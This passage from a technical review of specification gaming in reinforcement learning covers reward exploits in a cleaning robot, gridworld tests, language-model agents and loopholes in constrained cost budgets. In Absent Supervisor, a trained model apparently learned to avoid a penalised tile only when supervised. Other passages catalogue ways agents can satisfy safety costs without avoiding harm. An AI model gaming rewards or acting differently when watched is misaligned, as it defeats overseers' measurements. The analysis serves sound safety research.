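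Osei then trained two agents on a single layout. The baseline agent learned from the sensor reward plus a small bonus for approaching its next target, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The other agent also received a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. Covering dirt added 1 unit of cost, as did ending the 40-step episode with undelivered dirt. Covering dirt therefore earned a reward of 1 but incurred a penalty of 2. Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but it is a fixed penalty, because the multiplier stays at 2 throughout and there is no budget.

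| | Baseline | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times the agent covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations in each training batch | none | half |

The last two rows make it hard to credit the penalty with the whole gain, because the penalised agent trained for 60% longer and half of its data came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. Osei did not test the penalty and the demonstrations separately. In an earlier version, a fault let new data overwrite the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the true reward then fell back towards the baseline, which suggests that the demonstrations contributed to the gain.

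The agent probably stopped covering dirt because, with the penalty, doing so no longer increased its total reward. But removing that incentive does not show an agent the long sequence of moves that delivery requires, much of which it probably learned from the demonstrations. Training four agents for the same length of time, one for each combination of penalty and demonstrations, would separate the two effects.

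Osei also proves an exact relation between the three quantities over an episode:

sensor gain = true reward + cost

The proof is by cases on each unit of dirt. A unit that the robot covers, or picks up and keeps, adds 1 to the sensor gain and 1 to the cost. A unit that it delivers adds 1 to the gain and 1 to the true reward. A unit that it never touches adds nothing to the gain, the cost or the true reward. A hard cap of K on the cost would thus guarantee a true reward of at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

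The penalised agent had a sensor gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so by the same relation the cost must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered. The second exploit therefore survived, although Osei describes the final policy as free of both.

The baseline's figures are slightly inconsistent. The sensor should start at 20 (25 cells minus the bin and four dirty cells), so a final reading of 23 means a gain of 3, but Osei reports a gain of 2 and a cost of 2. If the robot was still holding a third unit at the end, both totals should be 3, and the relation would still hold.

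The relation is exact because Osei built the environment and put every exploit into the cost. Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt into a corner that the sensor misreads as clean. Each unit it swept there would add 1 to the sensor gain but nothing to the true reward or the cost. With X for the number of such units:

sensor gain = true reward + cost + X

A cap of K would then guarantee only that the true reward is at least the sensor gain minus K minus X, and nobody would measure X. The penalty would also steer the agent towards the corner, because sweeping would still earn 1, while covering would lose 1 overall. Osei cautions against assuming that the relation holds in other environments.

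### The dispute over constraints as a cure

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that a limit on harm is easier to specify than the right penalty and may carry over better between tasks than a reward. The cleaning robot example gives some support for constraints, because once the designer had identified an exploit and could detect it, adding a cost to it was enough to remove the robot's incentive to use it.

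Critics reply that a constraint is itself a specification, with the same gaps as any other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls explicitly listing all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". The earlier warning that stronger algorithms find more loopholes also applies to hand-written constraints, according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

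Ray and colleagues concede that errors in the cost function can be dangerous, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that hand-written rules can work in narrow domains where a designer can list everything the agent should not do. The two sides mostly disagree about how many real tasks are that narrow. A designer could come close to a complete list for a robot arm that repeats one movement inside a cage, but not for a household robot, which can damage almost anything in the house.

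The effect of an incomplete list of harms also depends on how far an agent can substitute omitted harms for measured ones. If it can, the list may do more harm than having no constraint, as in the example of the three routes. Otherwise, the list still removes the harms it names, and designers can extend it as they discover more. The evidence from the cleaning robot supports constraints against known, measurable exploits, but not the stronger claim that constraints prevent exploits nobody has thought of, because the robot's cost function left no exploits out.

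### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Leike and colleagues built small test worlds to study such gaps. In some of them, the agent learns from a reward that leaves out part of what the designer wants, and the researchers judge the agent by a score it can't see. Three of these worlds are especially relevant here.

In the Absent Supervisor environment, the short path to the goal crosses a punishment tile. Crossing it loses the agent 30 points if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points in every episode. The measured cost of crossing the tile is therefore accurate in supervised episodes and zero in the rest.

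In Boat Race, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing around the track, but the hidden score counts only progress around the track. In Tomato Watering, the reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, and they all look watered if it puts a bucket over its head.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents on these worlds. Both earned high rewards but low hidden scores in all three. They took the short path when the supervisor was absent, went back and forth over the arrow tile, and used the bucket.

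In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the same worlds into text for language models. The prompt shows the grid as characters, identifies the agent's symbol and lists the four possible moves. It does not mention a goal, a reward or any safety rule. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps without any training on the task. Each cell in the table gives the average observed reward, then the hidden score.

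| Model | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming emerges without training. The gaps are real, but it is doubtful that the models were gaming the reward, since they knew nothing about it. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. The gap arose because half the episodes had no punishment, and a model that never noticed the supervisor would produce the same gap.

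Some failures also happened because the model had not been told the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told. High hidden scores can also be accidental. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

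The training experiments are better evidence about optimisation. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO samples several episodes from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. Training used only the observed reward, with no cost constraint. The table gives the results for the two larger models, again with the observed reward first.

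| World and model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 / −56 | about 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 / −62.5 | about 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 / −23 | about 22 / 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 / −29 | about 22 / 0 |

(The first row describes two of three training runs, since the third stalled. The 14B runs ended before training had converged.)

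In these four cases, the observed reward was at most 6 points above the hidden score before training and 15 to 22 points above it afterwards. The hidden score still rose by 23 to 88 points, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve hidden performance. The untrained models could barely do the tasks, so learning to reach the goal raised both scores.

The 14B result in Absent Supervisor looks like real exploitation of missing coverage. If the rewards match those of the 2017 version, reaching the goal earns 50, so an agent that crossed the tile in every episode could not have a hidden score above 20. The 14B model scored about 25, so it must have avoided the tile in some episodes. The gap of 15 is half the punishment of 30, which implies that the model crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. It had apparently learned to avoid the tile only when the supervisor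 was present. The 7B model's scores fit an agent that always crossed.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. In their view, a capable model immediately finds a rewarding strategy and settles on it before discovering the safe one. They tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history, and rewarding it for choosing more randomly. None of these closed the gap.

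A simpler explanation for those negative results is that the observed reward is never higher for the safe behaviour. In an unsupervised episode, the safe path is longer and earns less. In Boat Race, laps earn no more than going back and forth. Even an agent that had explored everything would cross the unsupervised tile and have no reason to prefer laps. Correcting this requires changing what the reward or the cost measures.

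### General penalties for side effects

Any list of harms may be incomplete, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects without naming them. Such a penalty needs a baseline state to compare with the current one, and a measure of the difference between them.

One simple way to discourage harms that the cost function omits is to reward the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. This stops working when the task requires an irreversible action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The robot loses the reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward no longer discourages it from setting the kitchen on fire.

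Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might later want to reach. If reaching a state would take n steps from the present and n′ steps from the baseline, the penalty for that state is:

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent could have reached a state with an intact vase in 5 steps if it had done nothing. If its actions increase the distance to 8 steps, the penalty is 0.59 − 0.43 = 0.16. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach that state, and the penalty is the full 0.59. The total penalty is the average over all states, so it grows with the number of states the agent makes unreachable.

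The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. It gets credit only for tasks that it could also have completed after doing nothing. In an environment without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

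Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's prospects for a set of k auxiliary goals:

penalty = (λ/k) × Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

Q_i(s,a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. The hope is that destructive actions change how well the agent could achieve many goals at once, including goals nobody specified.

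Krakovna and colleagues compared several penalties in gridworlds. In the sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it, and the agent should leave it alone. In the others, the quickest path breaks a vase or pushes boxes into places where nobody can retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes |
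|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, learned by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method worked in every world it could handle, but it ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box. In that world, the network reduced the side effects from 3 to about 1.

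*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others. Disturbing nearby green patterns does not affect the reward, but the safety score measures how much the agent disturbs them. When agents trained on reward alone, their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early on as they learned to concentrate on their goals, then stopped falling even as performance kept improving.

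Turner and colleagues tested their penalty on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal, which a network derived from random exploration. The penalised agent caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the side effects that an unpenalised agent caused. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on one. These agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, but in a separate experiment on one task, the penalty still reduced side effects when every episode used a new level.

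A general penalty can prevent a good deal of harm that nobody listed, with little loss of reward, but a good deal of harm remains. Turner and colleagues found that penalising every changed cell prevented more side effects than the general penalty on two of the tasks, where all change came from the agent. Penalising every changed cell failed on the task with random growth, where the agent usually earned no reward.

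### Satisfying the penalty without avoiding the harm

A general penalty is still a measured cost, and an agent can reduce it in ways its designers did not intend. Without a baseline, the future-task agent took the sushi off the belt before anyone could eat it, because an eaten dish is no use for future tasks. Adding the baseline removed this incentive, since the dish would also have been eaten if the agent had done nothing.

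The choice of baseline creates other problems. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised agents for each cell that differed from its starting value. In levels where new yellow patterns appear at random, the penalty also counted this natural growth, so the agents destroyed it. They disturbed the yellow patterns more than unpenalised agents did, and would destroy the sources of new growth if given the chance. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the shift of harm from route A to route B, though the cause was different. The penalty did count changes to the yellow patterns, but destroying them lowered it.

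Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent avoids that error, but the designer must choose whether the comparison starts at the beginning of the episode or at the latest step. Attainable utility preservation uses the latest step, and Krakovna and colleagues show how this can fail. A robot has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The cost function can penalize the robot for the vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close the door. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a more dangerous case, in which a driving agent concludes that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

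A baseline from the start of the episode gives the robot a reason to close the door, but it can also reward undoing good results. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may finish its task and then restore the outcome that would have occurred if it had done nothing. If a robot earned a one-time reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

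An agent can also keep its logged cost low under these penalties by doing nothing. In SafeLife, large penalties on changed cells pushed agents towards inaction, and a strong enough attainable utility penalty stopped the agent from moving at all.

Some harms would not register in any of these measures. Turner and colleagues note that distant effects may not show up in an agent's auxiliary values. An action can also do harm without destroying anything or blocking any future task, as when a robot reads a private letter and puts it back.

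Despite these faults, a general penalty could improve a partial constraint without being very accurate. In the three-route example, a penalty that counted only a fifth of the damage to gardens would raise the cost of route B from 1 to 2. This exceeds the cap of 1, so the robot would take route C. But general penalties also apply to harmless changes. If this one added 1 to the cost of route C too, no route would meet the cap. Designers would have to raise the cap to 2, and the robot would take route B again.

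## Loopholes in how cost is summed over time and episodes

A budget on total cost may fail to limit harm even when the cost function labels every step correctly and leaves no harm out. The total depends on how the algorithm adds up costs within an episode and combines them across episodes, so two policies that do very different amounts of harm can have the same measured cost.

### Discounting and late harm

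Many constrained algorithms discount costs in the budget as well as in the critic, so a cost t steps into the episode counts for only γ^t of its value. Designers who want to limit the number of violations then have to convert that number into a discounted total. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give a conversion for episodes of N steps in which each violation costs 1:

d = rate × (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) ≈ rate/(1 − γ)

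The "rate" is the share of steps on which a violation is acceptable. In the navigation experiments, the rate was 10% and γ was 0.99, so the budget was 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The designers intend at most 100 violations over an episode of 1,000 steps.

The conversion assumes that violations occur evenly throughout the episode, but nothing forces a policy to spread them out. Suppose a policy commits no violations before step 230 and then one at every step until the end, at step 999. It commits 770 violations, with a discounted cost of:

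0.99^230 + 0.99^231 + … + 0.99^999 ≈ 9.9

This is within the budget of 10, although the policy commits almost eight times the intended number of violations. A policy that violated the constraint at every step from the start would exceed the budget at its eleventh violation.

A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the loophole. With γ at 0.999, the full formula gives a budget of 63, which allows up to 158 violations at the end of the episode. The shorter formula gives a budget of 100, which allows up to 240, because it doesn't account for the episode ending.

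Training could favour late harm if the most rewarding places are dangerous and take time to reach, or if the agent can choose the order of its tasks. A delivery robot might complete its safe deliveries first and leave the dangerous ones until any harm adds little to the summed cost. The policy only needs some indication of how much time has passed, such as the robot's position or the number of parcels left.

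Ma and colleagues' formal constraint covers only the states in which episodes start, but their algorithm is less exposed to this loophole because in training it applies the limit to states sampled from the agent's whole experience. In the example, the policy's discounted cost from step 230 onward is about 100, ten times the limit. A policy that met the limit at every state it visited could average at most about 110 violations per episode.

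Other algorithms set the multiplier from undiscounted episode totals, so 770 violations would raise it. But if the critic still discounts at 0.99, a violation 500 steps after the action that caused it is weighted at only 0.7% of its full cost. The higher multiplier then mainly discourages actions that lead to violations soon afterward.

Discounting can also give endless harm a lower total cost than a finite effort to stop it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end. The agent can incur a cost of 1 per step forever, or costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps to reach the goal and none after that. The undiscounted totals are infinity and 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, they become 10 and 11.4, so the agent never goes to the goal. A discounted budget of 11 would even rule out going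 there.

These distortions affect how much harm a budget allows, but not whether the total cost is zero. Discounting never reduces a positive cost to zero, so a discounted total is zero only if the policy commits no violations. A budget of zero therefore closes the discounting loophole, if the agent can meet it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result, that the discounted value of reaching a safe region is positive in exactly the same cases as the undiscounted value.

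Designers can also stop discounting costs, but this makes the critic harder to train. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, an error in a later estimate shrinks by 1% at each step as bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, but it doesn't shrink when γ is 1. *SaFormer* (2023) compared methods that learn from fixed datasets. At a cost discount of 1, the two based on Q-learning, BCQ-L and CPQ, became extremely unstable and broke their constraints. SaFormer itself, a sequence model that takes the cost limit as an input, still performed well.

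### Harm at and after the end of an episode

An episode's cost total leaves out whatever happens after the last counted step. If a warehouse robot leaves a box in an aisle at step 990 of 1,000 and another robot hits it at step 1,010, the total will not include the collision.

One remedy is to penalize unfinished harm at the final step. The cleaning robot's cost function did this for undelivered dirt, yet the trained robot kept one unit. Osei attributes this to the robot not having learned an efficient delivery route yet, but discounting may also have contributed. Picking up dirt earned 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 came only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted penalty was smaller than the reward when 14 or more steps were left. The robot's input didn't include the time, so it couldn't detect when the penalty was close.

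The critic needs its own rule for time limits. When an episode reaches its limit, the program can either treat this as a real ending and use c as the target for the last step, or bootstrap past the limit and use c + γQ_C(s′,a′). Suppose a robot is heading towards a wall when time runs out, the last step has no cost, and the critic estimates the future cost at 20. With γ at 0.99, the first target is 0 and the second is 19.8. Using the first target trains the critic to predict no cost from heading towards the wall. If the state doesn't include the time step, this error also lowers the critic's estimate for the same situation in the middle of an episode.

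Experiments with rewards show that treating a time limit as a real ending affects what agents learn. In a gridworld with two goals, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that an agent trained this way did not learn the best policy for unlimited time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping past the limit, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that often reach it. A cost critic uses the same kind of update, so it should have the same problem. But correcting the critic does not correct the logged total cost, which still stops at the limit and may be used to set the multiplier.

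An agent that can end its own episode can also reduce its total cost by ending it early. Suppose a car in dense traffic earns a reward of 0.5 per step at an average cost of 0.2 per step, and the cost multiplier is 4. Each step then has a penalised reward of 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.3, so another 100 steps would bring −30. If leaving the road costs 1 and ends the episode, it brings only −4, so the car does better by leaving. Raising the multiplier to 5 widens the gap, with −50 for staying and −5 for leaving.

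Published examples of agents ending episodes to save cost are hard to find, and the closest result shows the opposite behaviour. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley found that a penalty for changed cells produced large losses soon after each episode began, which discouraged agents from starting new ones. The placement of the episode boundary affected what the agents learned, as it would in the car example.

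Some methods end the episode as a punishment. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) does this whenever the policy violates a constraint, arguing that an ideal policy would never need to handle what comes after a violation. *CaT* (2024), which trains walking robots, objects that the agent then never learns to recover from a violation. It instead cuts off future reward with a probability that rises with the size of the violation, while the robot keeps moving. Both methods deter violations only if the agent expects positive reward from continuing. An early ending would give the car in the example an incentive to violate the constraint.

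### Violations between checks

A cost function usually checks the state once per time step, so it can miss harm that begins and ends between two checks. Suppose a vehicle starts 30.5 metres before a pedestrian crossing that is 4 metres wide, and the cost function checks its position every half second, adding 1 each time the vehicle is on the crossing.

| Speed | Distance between readings | Measured cost |
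|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 0 |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1 |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 4 |

At 10 metres per second, the vehicle's readings fall at 30 and 35 metres, on either side of the crossing. Driving faster thus lowers the measured cost while making the crossing more dangerous. More frequent readings would detect the fast vehicle, but a cost that counts readings would still favour speed, because the fast vehicle spends less time on the crossing. To remove that incentive, designers would have to assign a cost to each crossing or to speed.

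Safety filters have the same problem if they hold each action until the next check. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the standard barrier condition relies on the controller computing and applying its input continuously. In the earlier barrier-function example, a robot had to stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and the filter allowed it to approach at 0.5 metres per second when it was 1 metre away. If the filter checks only every two seconds, the robot keeps that speed until the next check and reaches the wall.

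*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) replaces the rate of change with the change from one check to the next. In simplified form:

B(next) ≥ B(now) − γ(B(now)) + δ

Here γ is the function from the barrier condition, not the discount factor. The buffer δ accounts for motion between checks. If it is large enough, the theorem guarantees safety throughout each interval. With γ(B) equal to B and an illustrative buffer of 0.1 metres, the robot must still be at least 0.6 metres from the wall at the next check. It can therefore move at most 0.4 metres closer in two seconds, at 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.5.

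*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a small violation between checks. It proves that the violation will stay within whatever tolerance the designers choose if the error from holding actions is small enough, which frequent sampling can achieve.

### Costs that cancel

Some constraints compare the cost of each step with a threshold τ and add up the differences. A step below the threshold then contributes a negative number, which can cancel a violation elsewhere. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, remove the negative terms:

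usual sum: Σ (c − τ)

stepwise violation: Σ max(0, c − τ)

Suppose τ is 0.5 and an episode has nine steps with a cost of 0.4 and one with a cost of 1. The usual sum is 9 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = −0.4, so the episode passes. The stepwise violation is 0.5, because the nine mild steps no longer offset the dangerous one.

When researchers evaluate training, episodes under budget can also cancel out episodes over budget. If an algorithm alternates between policies that cost 45 and 5 against a budget of 25, its net violation over training is zero, even though half its policies were well over budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) therefore adds up violations across episodes without letting episodes under budget offset them.

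Negative costs create a more direct loophole. If designers assign a cost of 1 to a near miss and -0.1 to each step at a safe distance, ten safe steps cancel out one near miss. An agent could then idle in an empty car park to offset later near misses in traffic. The agent cannot do this if no step can have a negative cost.

To enforce a stepwise constraint, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, SUCBVI, marks the states whose cost appears to exceed τ. It then works backwards from the end of the episode, marking any earlier state from which every action might lead to a marked state. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those that avoid marked states.

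SUCBVI initially treats unfamiliar states and actions as safe, so it has to commit violations to discover which are unsafe. With S states and T steps of experience, the main term in its bound on total violation grows in proportion to √(ST), up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The SUCBVI paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general. The guarantee covers problems with a finite table of states, not neural networks, and it allows serious harm early in training.

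A stepwise constraint also doesn't limit the total harm from steps that each stay below its threshold. With τ at 0.5, an episode with a cost of 0.49 at each of 1,000 steps never violates the constraint, though its total cost is 490. Whether this matters depends on the type of harm. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends limits on the total for quantities such as energy use, and limits at every step for accidents and damage.

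*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) shows that an agent can behave differently when risk is summed over time than when only the maximum counts, though it used risk as a reward instead of a cost. The agent had to find dangerous situations for a mobile robot, and its reward was the sum of the risk at each step. It learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly instead of causing collisions. Ending an attempt after the agent had stayed near the robot for too long reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. When the reward was changed to the highest risk reached at any step, the behaviour disappeared from the test runs, and the agent found more collisions, and more varied ones.

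### Averages that hide the worst episodes

A CMDP budget limits the average cost over episodes, so the agent can exceed it in some episodes if it stays under it in others. Suppose half of all episodes start in a place where taking a risk earns 10 extra reward, and the other half start where it earns 2. The risk incurs a cost of 50 in both places. With a budget of 25, the best policy always takes the risk in the first place and never in the second. This behavior follows from the objective, so it occurs even with a perfect critic and perfect cost labels.

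Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern in *Sauté RL*, using a simulated double pendulum designed so that doing the task well tended to raise the safety cost. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian algorithm met the budget on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and in some episodes they behaved much like an unconstrained agent. This is the best evidence here that optimisation exploits the average, because the agents did better at the task in the episodes with higher safety costs.

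Ma and colleagues report a similar gap in Safety Gym. In a task where a simulated car collects goals, a Lagrangian version of PPO took dangerous actions on 9.8% of steps, within the 10% limit, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded that limit. This count alone does not show serious harm, because about half the episodes will exceed a limit near the middle of the distribution, possibly only slightly. With their own algorithm, which applies a limit to each starting state separately, only 8 episodes exceeded 10%. But it took dangerous actions on 6.1% of steps and earned less reward (7.5 against 11.0), so some of the improvement may come from greater caution overall.

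A better measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For α = 0.1 and 100 test episodes, it is the average of the ten highest costs. If 90 of those episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean is 10 and the CVaR is 100.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured both numbers for five standard algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25.

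| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
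| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows, however, the mean cost also exceeded the budget, at 47 to 87. Those policies failed the constraint that training was supposed to enforce, so they were not exploiting the average.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 was within budget, but its worst episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three-quarters of all its cost. In a second set of experiments, two policies on PointPush1, a box-pushing task, showed the same pattern, with mean costs of 20 and 8 and CVaRs of 204 and 76.

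These three cases show that a policy can meet the average budget and still have very high-cost episodes. They are weaker evidence of exploitation, because the extra harm brought little reward. CPO's return was about a ninth of the best return on its task, and the two box-pushing policies had returns of about zero. A policy that had learned to exploit the average should gain reward from its high-cost episodes, as the double-pendulum policies did.

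Harm late in an episode does not seem to explain the high costs either. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for one policy per task, and the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over much of their length, not just near the end.

### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of controlling the worst episodes in navigation, in 38 training runs with one seed each:

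- One group of agents maximised reward only in states from which a critic predicted that they could stay safe.
- Another received the remaining cost budget as part of the state.
- In a third, the multiplier responded to the worst of the last ten episodes or to the spread of their costs.
- The last group used a distributional critic to penalise actions with a high predicted CVaR.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tested only the last two methods. They suggest that hazards may occupy the places the robot has to visit, though they did not isolate the cause. That could explain the loss of return, but it doesn't fully explain the high costs, because a robot that stood still away from fixed hazards would incur no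 cost. These agents had probably also failed to learn a safe fallback.

The number of hazards had a large effect in another single-seed test on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The two-hazard result did not fit this trend, with a CVaR of 116 and slightly negative return even though 94% of episodes were within budget.

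Tighter constraints worked much better in locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC, which combines optimistic exploration with a CVaR penalty, kept the CVaR within budget for every seed on three of four robots. On the fourth, four of five seeds stayed within budget and the other had a CVaR of 28.3.

The CVaR penalty was not essential to this success. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized average cost instead, CVaR stayed near zero on both robots they tested, and returns were at least as high on the one robot where the comparison was fair. An ordinary Lagrangian algorithm also had a CVaR of zero on one of these robots when they trained it with a budget of 10 instead of 25, though with only one seed.

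Locomotion may be easier because a robot that learns to run below the limit can do so in almost every episode. In navigation, each episode has a new layout, and safe episodes with high returns were rare or absent. All the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so the experiments cannot show which difference between the two types of task matters.

### What each rule accepts

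The alternatives to a discounted average rule out different patterns of harm. The table compares five rules on four invented policies. Each episode has 1,000 steps, each violation has a cost of 1, and the designers want at most 100 violations per episode.

- The late policy commits 770 violations at the end of every episode.
- The uneven policy commits 800 in one episode out of ten and none in the others.
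- The rare policy commits 900 in one episode out of 100 and none in the others.
- The steady policy commits 90 in every episode.

For the last three, the violations are spread evenly within the episodes that contain them.

| Rule | Late | Uneven | Rare | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discounted cost at most 10 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Average cost at most 100 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
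| CVaR of the worst tenth at most 100 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Cost at most 100 in every episode | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| No violation at any step | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The CVaR rule still averages costs, but only over the worst tenth of episodes. It accepts the rare policy because one episode with 900 violations and nine with none average 90. The CVaR estimate is also less reliable than an average over all episodes, since it uses only ten episodes from a test of 100. If training applies the CVaR limit to discounted costs, the late policy can pass again.

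The rule against any violation is hard to train for directly. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with a budget near zero often either fail to improve or go over the budget. Such a rule, like a safety filter, has to account for later steps, so they instead limit the expected discounted cost from every state the agent visits to a small number δ, set to 0.1.

With γ at 0.99, this limit rules out a violation that is certain to happen if it is up to 229 steps ahead. A violation with a 20% chance breaks the limit only if it is at most 68 steps ahead, and a single violation with a chance of 10% or less never breaks it. The limit therefore catches likely accidents well in advance but can allow unlikely ones, however severe, if every violation has a cost of 1.

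### Giving the agent its remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté RL, aims to keep every episode within budget. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out:

z_0 = d, z_next = (z − c)/γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for cost. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty at each step instead. The method requires nonnegative costs, so that an episode that has exceeded its budget cannot get back within it.

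If the discount factor γ_c is 0.99 and the budget is 10, the remaining budget of an agent that commits no violations grows by about 1% per step, reaching about 101 after 230 steps. The agent could then commit a violation at every step forever, because the growth would replace what each violation used. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in all their experiments, which prevents this.

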